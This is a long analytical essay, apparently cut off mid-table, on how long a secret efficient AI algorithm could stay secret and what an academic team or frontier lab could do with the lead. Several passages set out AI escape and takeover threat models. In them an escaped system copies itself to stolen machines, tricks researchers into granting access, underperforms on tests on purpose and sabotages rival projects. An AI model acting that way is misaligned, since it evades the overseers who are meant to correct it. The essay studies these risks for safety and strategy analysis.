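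The 82 exceptions are more relevant to someone with a secret that might not last. In 80 of them, the leader spent its extra income on hardware, used more AI as a result, learned from using it and earned still more. A holder that had turned its secret into money and data centres might therefore stay ahead even after everyone else had the algorithm, because more chips would let it run more copies of the system. But this would be slow. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about 14.5 years for the leader to become 100 times as rich through such accumulation, compared with about 10 when better AI speeds up AI research.

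Sytsma's model suits many small secrets better than a single large one. Even at the bottom of his range, copying alone takes more than two years to halve the gap in quality, but a rival that learned a compact algorithm could close most of the gap in a few months. He also leaves out alliances, military power and trade between the blocs other than capital flows.

The holder has a reason to hide its lead as well as its method. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower tries to cut off the leader's chips and slow its research once the leader is five times as rich. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap, the strongest version of this policy prevented it in 93% of those with a negative λ but only 12% of those with a positive λ. Starting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. A follower can start early only if it knows it is behind, and if a team sells and publishes nothing,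 there may be no income gap for its rivals to notice until the team starts using its system.

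## What could the holder do with the time?

Before it has power over anyone, a team that starts using its system still has to recognise what it has found, train a full version, run many copies, turn their work into money or more chips, and get things done in the physical world. Some of these steps could take days and others years, and a better algorithm doesn't speed them all up equally.

### From an algorithm to a trained system

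The team may not know at first that it has anything special. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes compares the algorithms that will soon become superintelligence to probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that handle uncertainty. It has a few commercial uses and some enthusiastic supporters, but most people ignore it. Testing might not help much, because a system that keeps learning can fail a test and work out the answer a few days later. Nobody has estimated how long the team would take to recognize what it has, but it will probably need at least one full training run.

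Byrnes's estimate of a couple of weeks for that run assumes that a machine could learn more than 100 times as fast as a person by thinking faster, gathering experience in many copies at once and wasting less time. At 100 times the speed, a person's first 20 years of learning would take about ten weeks, so finishing in two weeks requires a speed-up of about 500. He thinks researchers will find such speed-ups early, since nobody would wait a year for a run to finish if a few months' work could make it much shorter. But if they do that work after the discovery, it will use up months of the lead.

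### Fifty cards or a million

Once the team has trained one system, it can make copies for free, but each copy needs hardware to run on. If a human-level system needs one gaming card, as Byrnes guesses, a team with 50 cards can run 50 systems. Running around the clock, they work as many hours as 210 people with 40-hour weeks. Someone with a million cards can run a million systems, which work as many hours as 4.2 million people.

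Fifty tireless experts would greatly help a start-up. But Byrnes pictures superintelligence as a million sped-up von Neumanns, which by his own figures would take at least a million cards. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no cleverer than people could still threaten humanity because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources, but fifty AIs are far too few to outnumber people.

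The team is worse off if each system needs more than one card. Greenblatt expects a stage at which training an expert-level system takes about 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and running one might also take a lot of computing power. Another reader of Byrnes's essay used OpenAI's o3 model to compare chips with brains by how quickly they pass signals along connections, instead of by arithmetic, and got an estimate of 5,000 modern chips to match one brain. The reader hadn't checked the estimate, so it mostly shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of measure.

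| Cards needed to run one system | Systems on 50 cards | Systems on a million cards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1,000,000 |
| 20 | 2 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 200 |

Cheaper training lets more people build capable systems without removing the advantage of those who own the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better system, so a company that spent $1,000 in 2021 could do better than newcomers who spent $5.

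The advantage shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget hardly helps there. But general intelligence has no obvious ceiling at the human level. Byrnes thinks developers could add neurons, run the system faster and merge what different copies have learned, all of which would use more chips.

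Greenblatt expects that around the level of the best humans, ten times as much computing power will add about 1.2 standard deviations of ability, measured against the spread among people. At that rate, going from 50 cards to a million, a 20,000-fold increase, would add 5.2 standard deviations. That is roughly the gap between an average person and the best in a city of eight million. Nobody knows whether the rate would hold over so wide a range, but the owner of a million cards could clearly choose between running more systems and running better ones.

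This matters most when the secret gets out. Suppose the team has its 50 systems do research for six months, which adds up to 25 years of work by one system. A rival with a million cards then learns the algorithm and trains its own version. If research divided up perfectly, the rival's systems would do 25 years of work in 13 minutes. In practice many steps have to wait for earlier ones. If speed rises only with the square root of the number of systems, the rival works 141 times as fast:

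√(1,000,000 ÷ 50) ≈ 141

The rival then needs about 31 hours to repeat the team's six months of research, or a little over nine days if speed rises only as the 0.3 power. A team that has spent its whole secrecy period on research can therefore lose its lead within weeks of a rival getting a working system. The team will keep an advantage only in things that more researchers can't quickly reproduce, such as chips or factories.

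Kokotajlo ran into the same problem in his exchange with Davidson. To show that even a small country could win, he imagined Israel six months ahead of the United States in an intelligence explosion, with 5% of the world's computing power while the United States had more than ten times as much. He withdrew the example almost immediately because he thought America would catch up "pretty fast" with that many chips. He then assumed that America would need another six months to reach superintelligence, and thought Israel would probably win in that case. A country with 5% of the world's chips would still have far more computing power than a team with 50 cards.

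### Opportunities nobody has used

Byrnes thinks starting resources matter much less than this. He uses "free energy" to mean unexploited opportunities for an AI to gain power and influence. These include profitable deals nobody has made, people nobody has yet manipulated, and chips nobody has hacked, secured or made too expensive to rent.

A superintelligence may find many opportunities that a person or a mediocre AI could not exploit, such as easy profits in a market. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips by the time one exists to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems. An AI that stole some of those chips would be better able to steal the rest, so the first one to start could get far ahead of the others. He thinks it could earn or steal a great deal of money and break into nearly every computer system within days or weeks.

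A small team could grow remarkably fast on paper even if its systems did only honest work. Suppose a card costs $2,500 and the system running on it earns $30 an hour around the clock. That is about $5,000 a week, so each card pays for another in half a week. Going from 50 cards to a million takes

log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 50) ≈ 14.3 doublings

or about seven weeks.

The team would run into trouble long before then. A million cards like the RTX 4090 draw about 450 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station, and suppliers don't keep a million of them in stock for an unknown customer. A million new remote workers would also push wages well below $30 an hour. Above all, the team would have to sell its systems' work, which it had avoided to keep the secret. Financial trading would attract less attention, and Pilz and colleagues point out a small advantage can bring outsized rewards there because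 AI models compete directly with one another.

Large chip owners could also remove some of the opportunities the holder would otherwise exploit. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these owners could have their best models find security flaws before weaker models exploit them. This would help against a small team's early systems, but less against a system far more capable than the defenders' own models, which is the case Byrnes has in mind.

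His argument also covers what an AI could take for itself. He expects a superintelligence to be badly misaligned without a technical breakthrough. The people who found the algorithm might send their system to gather chips and then find that they controlled neither the chips nor the system.

Even if Byrnes is right about free energy, the outcome eventually depends on chips. As Mowshowitz writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, once AI can do most work, economic power will depend heavily on how much AI one can run. A small team therefore has to acquire far more chips before a rival with plenty of them learns the secret. A superintelligence might steal enough within weeks, but a team that buys its chips and stays inconspicuous probably can't get enough in time.

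### What thinking can't hurry

Hacking and trading require only computers. Anything that involves machines or materials takes longer, so the case against a quick victory is strongest there. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used American government data on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast an economy run entirely by machines could grow, assuming AI as capable as people but no new technology. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock. Binder estimated that the automated economy could double its output about once a year.

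Hardly any of that economy exists yet. It would need robots, and the machine tools for making them are in short supply. Binder therefore expects total production to take several years to double at first. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

*The industrial explosion* describes a much faster start, in which people following an AI's instructions raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Binder's figures may be too low because he assumed production methods would stay as they were in 2017. But a tenfold gain requires millions of workers to take instructions from an AI, and a holder couldn't arrange that in secret.

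Binder calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year gives the leader four times its rival's production. At that growth rate, a six-month lead gives it only 41% more. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, an interview, suggests that twice a rival's output could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. Doubling a rival's output would take a one-year lead at Binder's growth rate. But his model economy only makes more of what factories made in 2017, so doubling its output would not give the leader a 30-year technological advantage.

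A head start also multiplies whatever the holder begins with. By quadrupling its production, an industrial country could build a huge arsenal, while a team in a rented workshop would still produce only as much as four such workshops.

Even an AI company with plenty of money would depend on suppliers. Davidson's example was ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Kokotajlo replied that the AI company could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or outbid it for its suppliers, and build its own machines in under six months. Davidson answered that ASML keeps its secrets in its employees' heads and on computers with no internet connection. Its factories also contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output, so he thought replacing it would take months even with far better AI.

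Kokotajlo also thought a superintelligence might do without conventional factories. He gave a more than 5% but less than 50% chance that many superintelligences working together could develop nanotechnology in under three months. They would work out most of the theory first, then run the necessary experiments in parallel in perhaps thousands of laboratories around the world. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5%.

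Better theory can reduce the number of experiments needed, and money can pay for many at once, but neither makes cells divide or concrete set faster. Using thousands of laboratories might also lead the people in them to wonder who was paying. With only a few months, a holder would have to rely mainly on machines and weapons that other people had already built, and would get control of them mostly through hacking, money and persuasion.

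### Burning the lead on safety

A holder that wants to make its system safe needs far fewer chips and no factories. It can "burn" its lead by deliberately slowing down to test the system in isolation and correct it after each small improvement.

This works only while the algorithm is secret. Once people know how to build such a system, Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train one from scratch. If even one of them skipped the tests, the leader's caution would be pointless. Governments could hardly stop them all, because ten chips are easy to buy and almost impossible to track.

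But secrecy also prevents much of the work that would make the system safer. Byrnes considers three ways AI could reduce the danger, taken from the writer Joe Carlsmith: speeding up safety research, evaluating risks and restraining development. If the team tells nobody, outsiders can't evaluate its system, few people can work on the safety problem, and the rest of society can't prepare. If others find out, rivals will move too fast for any of this to help.

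That leaves the team with its own staff and its own system, but the team can't trust the system's advice on safety until it has made the system safe. Byrnes adds that by the time the system is good enough to help with safety research, turning it into a superintelligence will be much easier than doing that research.

Secrecy already hinders outside evaluators. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator at METR describes assessing risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to show in advance how each question related to the risk, so it couldn't just ask the companies to describe their training in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

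For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the answers. An employee testing one company's defences had to hide his progress from his manager for three weeks. When more people could talk about the findings, they raised many points that the small group hadn't considered. These companies were at least willing to admit outsiders and publish some of the results. A team hiding a compact algorithm would find either much riskier.

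Byrnes thinks deliberately using up a lead might slow takeoff by months at best, and he doesn't expect anyone to do it. Others who start from language models give similar figures for a company acting alone. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) allows two to nine months for a leading company, one to three years with US government support, and ten years with strong international cooperation.

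*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company keeps improving its AI until the AI can take over both AI research and safety work. It then stops making the AI generally more capable and spends most of its lead making it trustworthy. Waiting this long makes the AI more dangerous, but a more capable AI also gets more safety work done each month. A four-month pause yields a year's worth of safety research if the AI makes that research three times as fast, and more than three years' worth if it makes it ten times as fast.

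The company saves part of its lead because the AIs that take over its work will also need time to proceed carefully. Even then, the plan describes a takeover by misaligned AIs as "arguably the most likely outcome", since a few months may not be enough to solve the alignment problem.

A leader can slow down and keep almost all of its lead if its rival advances mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, because the rival then slows down too. A team with a single compact algorithm couldn't count on this, because a rival that stole the algorithm could keep advancing without stealing anything else.

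Some people would rather give up the secret lead and gain time by agreement. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until around 2040. Developers would publish the designs and training methods used in their largest data centres, and companies in several countries would reach comparable levels of capability. Planned Obsolescence favours this openness, but acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and America would lose much of its lead.

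The deal depends on inspectors knowing where people train powerful AI. If ten chips are enough to train it, they won't know, and publishing the method would give it to everyone they missed. Byrnes thinks even banning closed AI would only make takeoff faster. If he is right about the hardware, a few secret months may be all the time anyone gets for safety work. But if Greenblatt is right that early versions will need huge clusters, governments could find those clusters, and an agreement might allow years for that work.

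## What if a small academic team found it?

Many researchers who experiment with toy models of brain-like learning work at universities. A small team there might have a professor, two postdocs, five doctoral students and ten data-centre chips bought with a grant.

A small academic team has some advantages in keeping the secret. With eight people, the chance that somebody exposes it within a year is only about 0.2%, even at Grimes's highest leak rate. The team sells nothing that a rival could study, ten chips don't stand out on a campus, and spies would have to hear of the group before they could target it.

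Most other things about university life make the secret harder to keep. Students need papers to get their doctorates, universities usually make theses public, and most new PhDs in AI go to work in industry. With an average stay of four years, nearly two of the seven students and postdocs would leave each year. If each had a one in four chance of explaining the algorithm to new colleagues, that would add about 0.4 leaks a year, not far below the made-up rate of 0.6 for a whole company with ordinary security.

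The code probably sits on a departmental server and in a private GitHub repository. Their security might keep out an amateur with $1,000, the weakest attacker in the RAND study, but probably not a professional with $10,000. If the students use Claude or GPT to write their code, they also send the algorithm to a frontier AI company's servers. The company's terms limit what it may do with the code, but a cautious team would use an open-weight model on its own machines.

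The team may not have the right to keep the discovery secret. American universities usually own what their staff invent. If a federal grant paid for a patentable invention, the university must tell the funding agency within two months of the researchers reporting it. Patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing.

### Would the team know what it had?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects the new approach to struggle for attention and money until it can do things that language models can't, and language models can already do a lot. A small academic team whose system learned like a toddler would probably describe it in a paper with modest test scores and put the code online, because the result wouldn't seem important enough to keep secret. By the time the system surprised anyone, the team could hide only the last one or two steps, since the rest would already be public.

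Commenters on the essay disagreed about how sudden the surprise would be. One argued that evolution improves brains in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful by itself. A partial copy should then do something useful too, which would give some warning to the team and everyone who reads its papers. Another replied that engineers also developed the steam engine gradually, but a modern one copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place. The same could be true of a copy of the brain. The team would then get no warning, though anyone who had followed its work might be only one piece behind.

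The second reader also suggested that rat brains may already contain all the basic insights. A researcher with a good model of a rat's brain could then "just change one number" and perhaps buy more chips. A team studying rats might publish the model before anybody thought to try this.

Even a published idea can go unnoticed. Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that some researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but computers so small that their demonstrations convinced nobody. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997, and Google began using it to transcribe voicemail and voice searches only around 2015. A team whose crucial paper had gone unread could still have a lead, because only the team would know the paper mattered. I wouldn't expect an idea to be neglected for 18 years now, since a rival could test it on a few chips.

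### Publish, sell or found a company

If the team publishes after realising what it has, the secrecy ends that day. A demonstration would make people read the paper. The owners of the largest data centres would soon have the best systems, and any lead would then be one company's lead over another.

Sutskever was once on a small academic team whose lead lasted about a year. In 2012 he, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used two graphics cards to train AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs. It won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. They published the method that December, and several teams using the same approach beat AlexNet's score in the next year's contest. Many more researchers now know how to train large networks on graphics cards, so rivals today would probably catch up in much less than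 a year.

A government would have trouble preventing publication. Byrnes points out that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm. It spread anyway, and the courts found the restrictions unconstitutional.

The three Toronto researchers also set up a company with no products and auctioned it. After DeepMind and Microsoft dropped out, the team stopped the bidding at $44 million and chose Google over Baidu. Since the method was already public, Google was mainly paying to hire the researchers.

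A secret algorithm would be harder to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge what information is worth until it has the information, and then it no longer needs to pay. The team could get round this by showing bidders what its trained system can do and handing over the algorithm only after the winner signs a contract. The winning company would then hold the lead and keep the algorithm secret with better security than the team had. But every losing bidder would know that the algorithm existed and who had found it, and could start looking for it or try to hire one of the students.

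Founding a company lets the team keep its lead for longer, but investors will want to know something about what they are funding. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Sutskever founded with two others in June 2024, is the best-known small company that withholds its methods. It published no research in its first two years, according to the Chinese news site Jiqizhixin (*Ilya新模型要来了？*, 2026). Dina (*Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026) described it as having no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion. Sutskever told Patel that staying out of the market lets a company avoid the "rat race", although he also saw value in letting the public see powerful AI.

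Nvidia, which also sells chips to SSI's competitors, studied SSI's highly confidential research before making a large investment that SSI announced in July 2026, Zhidongxi reported in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). SSI had already lost a co-founder, Daniel Gross, who was its chief executive until Meta hired him in mid-2025, according to the directory Komo.

That August, Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at another of its backers, said he had access to the year's most important new model. He didn't name the developer, but people quickly guessed it was SSI. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported a theory that the model updates its own weights while it reads, so it keeps what it learns.

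A rival couldn't build the system from this information alone, and the theory may be wrong. But a rival who believed the theory would know which problem to work on. SSI also has a famous founder and had raised billions before it showed the public anything. An unknown professor would probably have to reveal more than SSI did, even to raise a smaller amount.

SSI's experience also suggests that a few chips aren't enough. It wanted Nvidia's money to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, because its research was now "worth scaling". Sutskever had told Patel that a company needs only moderate computing power to prove a new idea, but that having much more helps it build the best system. The team in this example could prove its idea and still need a very rich partner.

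### Tell a government, or nobody

A government can offer money, guards and legal penalties for leaks, but the team would first have to get its attention. Szilard drafted a letter about atomic bombs that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. It reached President Roosevelt in October, and the first grant was $6,000. The government did not commit to building a bomb until around the end of 1941. Officials today probably hear from many people who think they have invented general intelligence, so the team would need a convincing demonstration. If the officials believed it, they and their advisers would also know the secret. The state would then effectively hold the lead, and might take over the project.

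The team could also stay silent, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to do. MIRI is a small AI safety non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Its *2018 Update* (Nate Soares, 2018) announced that most new results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

The comparison is fairly close, because MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains today's neural networks. It wanted foundations that would be easier to understand and align, and didn't aim to beat existing methods on efficiency. But Soares couldn't rule out that the ideas would also help people build more powerful AI, perhaps years later.

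Soares also had a practical reason for secrecy. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish. At closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared, they reported thinking more freely. Soares expected the policy to speed up the research overall, even though recruiting people, getting useful criticism and raising money would be harder. He also acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited to release something, the more likely others were to find it independently.

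Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or the team had done the work badly. Progress had been too slow, and some of the staff left. Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) said it was very unlikely that alignment research anywhere would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

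The technical details seem to have stayed private, which suggests that people who believe a secret is dangerous can keep it even after some of them leave. That is weak evidence, though, because few companies would pay for a method its inventors had given up on. Raising money was less of a problem than Soares had feared. Donors gave MIRI about $6.4 million in 2020 for work they mostly couldn't see. But they already knew and trusted MIRI, and an obscure university group probably wouldn't have donors like that.

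MIRI's outcome also shows how little outsiders can learn from silence. From 2018 to 2020 they couldn't tell whether MIRI was close to a breakthrough or stuck, and they can't tell with SSI either. This uncertainty would help a successful team, since rivals can't chase every group that stops talking. But silence would also deprive the team of critics who might point out that it was wrong, or that it had found something much bigger than it realised.

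The team might also have to stay silent for years. If 30 person-years of work remained, eight people would need 45 months to finish it, while a rival with 60 engineers would need six. The secret would have to last 39 months just for the team to finish at the same time as the rival. At the illustrative rates for ordinary security, the chance of that is less than 1%, and most of the original students would have graduated by then. If only three person-years of work remained, the secret would have to last about four months, and the chance of that is 58%.

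### What could eight people do with it?

The team must also be able to afford the training. A commenter on Byrnes's essay put the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. Byrnes's own figures imply an upper bound of a fifth as much computation, or about $40,000. A research grant could cover either amount. But if early versions need a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime, as Greenblatt expects, one training run would cost about $200 million. The team could then prove that it had found something but couldn't exploit it, and whoever paid for the chips would gain the lead.

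On most views of takeoff, the team has no realistic way to gain a decisive strategic advantage by itself. Davidson and Houlden's software explosion starts in a company with many chips, and in the slower takeoffs that Lifland and Christiano expect, the secret would probably get out before the takeoff was over. A university group could contribute the crucial idea in any of these cases, but somebody else would use it.

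The exceptions are Yudkowsky's early view and the fast end of Byrnes's range, where one cheap training run could produce a superintelligence. The superintelligence could then find money and chips that no person would know how to get. The team would need to keep the secret for only a few days or weeks after the run, and even a careless team might do that.

The team might not be in charge by then. Byrnes thinks superintelligence may well arrive while its developers are still testing and exploring their system, and he mainly expects it to escape onto the internet in a world much like today's. Far weaker systems have already escaped test environments. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (Yu, 2026) describes how OpenAI models being tested in July 2026 broke out and got into another company's systems. OpenAI employs people to prevent this, but a university group probably wouldn't have a single security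 specialist.

A superintelligence that escaped could copy itself to rented or stolen machines, trick the students into giving it more access, and deliberately do badly on tests to avoid alarming anyone. It might also delete the team's code or sabotage similar projects, since another system like it would compete with it for chips. The algorithm could then stay secret for longer than the team could have managed, but the AI would have the advantage instead of the team.

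An escape would be less dangerous if each copy of the system needed hundreds of cards, because the system would have to take over whole data centres, and their owners would probably notice. Investigators who recovered a copy would have the trained system and perhaps the algorithm too, which would end the team's lead.

Byrnes could be wrong about the system's motives. If the system did what the team asked, a professor and seven junior researchers would have to decide in secret and within days what to do with more power than any government has.

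## What if a frontier laboratory found it?

A frontier laboratory already has the chips and engineers that a university team would need a rich partner to provide. AI agents also write most of its code, so it could turn the idea into a working system sooner than anyone else. But it has far more people who could leak the idea, and many of them have friends at its rivals.

### From idea to system

If Greenblatt is right, early versions might need a $200 million training run, which a frontier laboratory could afford. With 100,000 data-centre chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it could finish that run in five weeks at full speed, or about three months at a more realistic 40%. If Byrnes is right that ten chips are enough, one team could train the system on chips that nobody else in the company would miss.

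Agents would speed up the engineering. If they tripled each engineer's output, 60 engineers could finish 30 person-years of work in two months instead of six. The other frontier laboratories have agents about as good, so they would catch up faster too. The discoverer would be well ahead of universities and of companies short of chips, but its only real advantage over its closest competitors would be the secret.

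A big company might be slow to see what it had. A researcher with a promising toy model has to compete for chips with colleagues whose improvements to language models produce results within months. To get the chips, the researcher has to explain the idea to managers and reviewers, so dozens of people may understand it before the company decides to hide it.

### Staff who leave and staff who talk

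How long the secret lasts depends heavily on how many people understand the algorithm. Suppose 10% of them move to a rival each year, and each person who moves has a 5% chance of explaining it there. That 5% is a fifth of the chance assumed for students, because employees sign confidentiality agreements and often own shares.

| People who understand it | Leavers a year | Leaks a year | Chance of no such leak in six months | Chance of no such leak in a year |
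|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.1 | 95% | 90% |
| 200 | 20 | 1 | 61% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 8% | Under 1% |

Both percentages are guesses, and people can talk without changing jobs. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck says he often gets good gossip about one AI company from friends at another. Researchers he knows through safety work usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others have volunteered what looked like important trade secrets.

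Buck guesses that joining a frontier laboratory would be worth about as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the company staff he asked gave similar answers. Although the laboratories compartmentalize their information, he thinks a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't.

Buck's figure of 2.5 months measures how useful the information is for making AI go well. He considers algorithms the least important part of that information for that purpose, so his figure is a poor estimate of how long a good algorithm stays secret. The gossip he hears is better evidence, because if an outsider hears valuable secrets without trying to build anything, a competitor who looks for them can probably learn more.

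Laboratories do keep some methods secret for a while. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the better rule for splitting computation between a larger model and more data before DeepMind published it. So at least three companies had the same insight before the public did, and any of them could have believed it was ahead.

OpenAI seems to have made the opposite mistake with the method behind o1. Buck has heard that the company wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the method. A laboratory that doesn't realise it has a lead may cut short its safety work to beat competitors who aren't working on the same method.

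Delaney and Acharya (2025) recount in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that in 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government broke into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models.

### What a lawsuit can protect

Companies increasingly sue over departing staff. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute this to fierce competition for engineers and the shortage of other legal protection for AI technology.

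The most relevant case so far went badly for Elon Musk's xAI, which had lost staff to OpenAI. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok chatbot to take to OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the next month. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026, finding that xAI had only pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time. She dismissed an amended version on 15 June and didn't allow another, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

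Lin reasoned that asking a new hire about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, since employers would otherwise risk liability whenever they interviewed someone. Li had also given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that, in Lin's view, xAI had failed to show that Li disclosed any of its secrets there. Someone who understood a compact learning algorithm could explain it in one or two slides of such a presentation.

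xAI has appealed. In its opening brief on 24 August, it argued that the decision sets "an impossibly high bar" and gives bad actors a way to avoid liability, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

OpenAI is now on both sides of a similar dispute. Apple sued it in July 2026, alleging that it had poached employees to gain access to Apple's hardware technology. On 27 November OpenAI filed counterclaims about an employee who left Apple to join it and returned to Apple six months later. OpenAI alleges that he accessed details of a new device and its plans for later ones, and that he may have joined to steal documents. Apple denies using him to get confidential information. *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, 400 people have moved to it from Apple. No court has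 tested these claims, but they give some idea of how much one person might learn in six months.

Even with a strong case, a laboratory would have trouble proving that a rival used its secret, a problem Lin's court never reached. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, discusses how xAI could have proved that OpenAI used anything xAI's former staff took. Code copied line by line leaves evidence, but a rival that heard an explanation and wrote its own program might leave none. The rival could also claim to have worked the method out from public papers or by studying a product, which is legal, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026).

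The threat of a lawsuit probably makes some employees more careful, but courts are slow. Nine months after xAI sued OpenAI, the case had been dismissed for the second time without reaching trial. A takeoff like the one in *AI 2027* would be mostly over in that time.

### Hiding an acceleration

Once the laboratory has a system that can do research, it may want to hide how fast its work is going as well as how the system learns. Signs of acceleration would spur on rivals and thieves, much as a public demonstration would, and might lead a government to shut the project down or take control of it. Delaney and Acharya add that a company whose AI speeds up research has little to gain commercially from selling the same tool to its competitors.

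The laboratory could keep selling older models to cover its costs, and perhaps sell a few trading firms access to something better at a very high price. From the outside, a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that runs internal agents. The laboratory would already have built most of its data centres, so a few months of unusually fast progress wouldn't require a conspicuous new site.

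AI workers would also make the secret easier to keep. A handful of senior researchers could direct thousands of them. The company could read everything the AI workers wrote, erase their memories and prevent them from leaving, none of which it could do to its human staff. It could transfer junior researchers to other projects instead of dismissing them, since many sudden departures would attract attention. Other AI systems could watch the company's computers for anyone collecting evidence. If an employee spoke out, people might dismiss the claim as hype unless logs or internal papers supported it.

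But the company would have to get to that point first. At the start of the acceleration it would still depend on hundreds of people, and a more important discovery would give each of them more reason to tell someone. It might need customers to use its newest system in order to improve it. It would certainly need money, and investors like to see growth. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed to go public, so they will soon have many more investors to satisfy.

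Competition is another reason for doubt. If a rival's cheaper model can do most of what customers want, a laboratory that holds back its best system loses sales and gets less from the secret than it hoped. Foreign intelligence services may find out anyway, and then the laboratory would mainly be hiding the acceleration from the public in its own country.

Outsiders could also notice the lead indirectly. If a company's research sped up but it still released a model every few months, each new model would be a bigger jump than the last. If it stopped releasing models and moved its chips to internal work, customers would find the service slower or more expensive. The early stage would be easy to hide, but running a million copies would be hard to hide. Keeping the secret for a few months seems plausible if only a small team knew at the start, but keeping it for a year would take a lot of luck.

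### How far ahead are internal models?

Laboratories already use models that the public can't. In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya reported that OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition, and that the company would not release it for months. At that time, models typically spent months in internal testing and use before release.

The gap was once longer. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for about ten. In 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview one month after its staff began using it, and Fable 5 followed about two months later. The unreleased Anthropic model that became known in early December seems to be three to six months ahead of the best public one. Companies don't have to publish such comparisons, so larger gaps may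 exist.

Buck expects competition to keep pushing companies to release their models quickly, unless AI speeds up one company's research so much that it is confident of staying ahead. That company could then hold back its best models, and the gossip might stop at the same time. A laboratory that alone had efficient general learning would be in that position, so outsiders would know least about its work when they most needed to know.

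### Which rules would force it to tell anyone?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring disclosure of a system that a company uses only internally. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, but "deploy" means making the model available to someone outside the company (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

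The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, so competitors wouldn't see them. Developers may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, such as when an AI deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, or when a loss of control injures or kills someone.

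"Large" means more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, which the leading laboratories easily exceed. The more important limit is the definition of a frontier model, which covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most estimates of what efficient general learning needs are far lower:

| Estimate of training computation | Operations | Compared with the legal threshold |
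|---|---|---|
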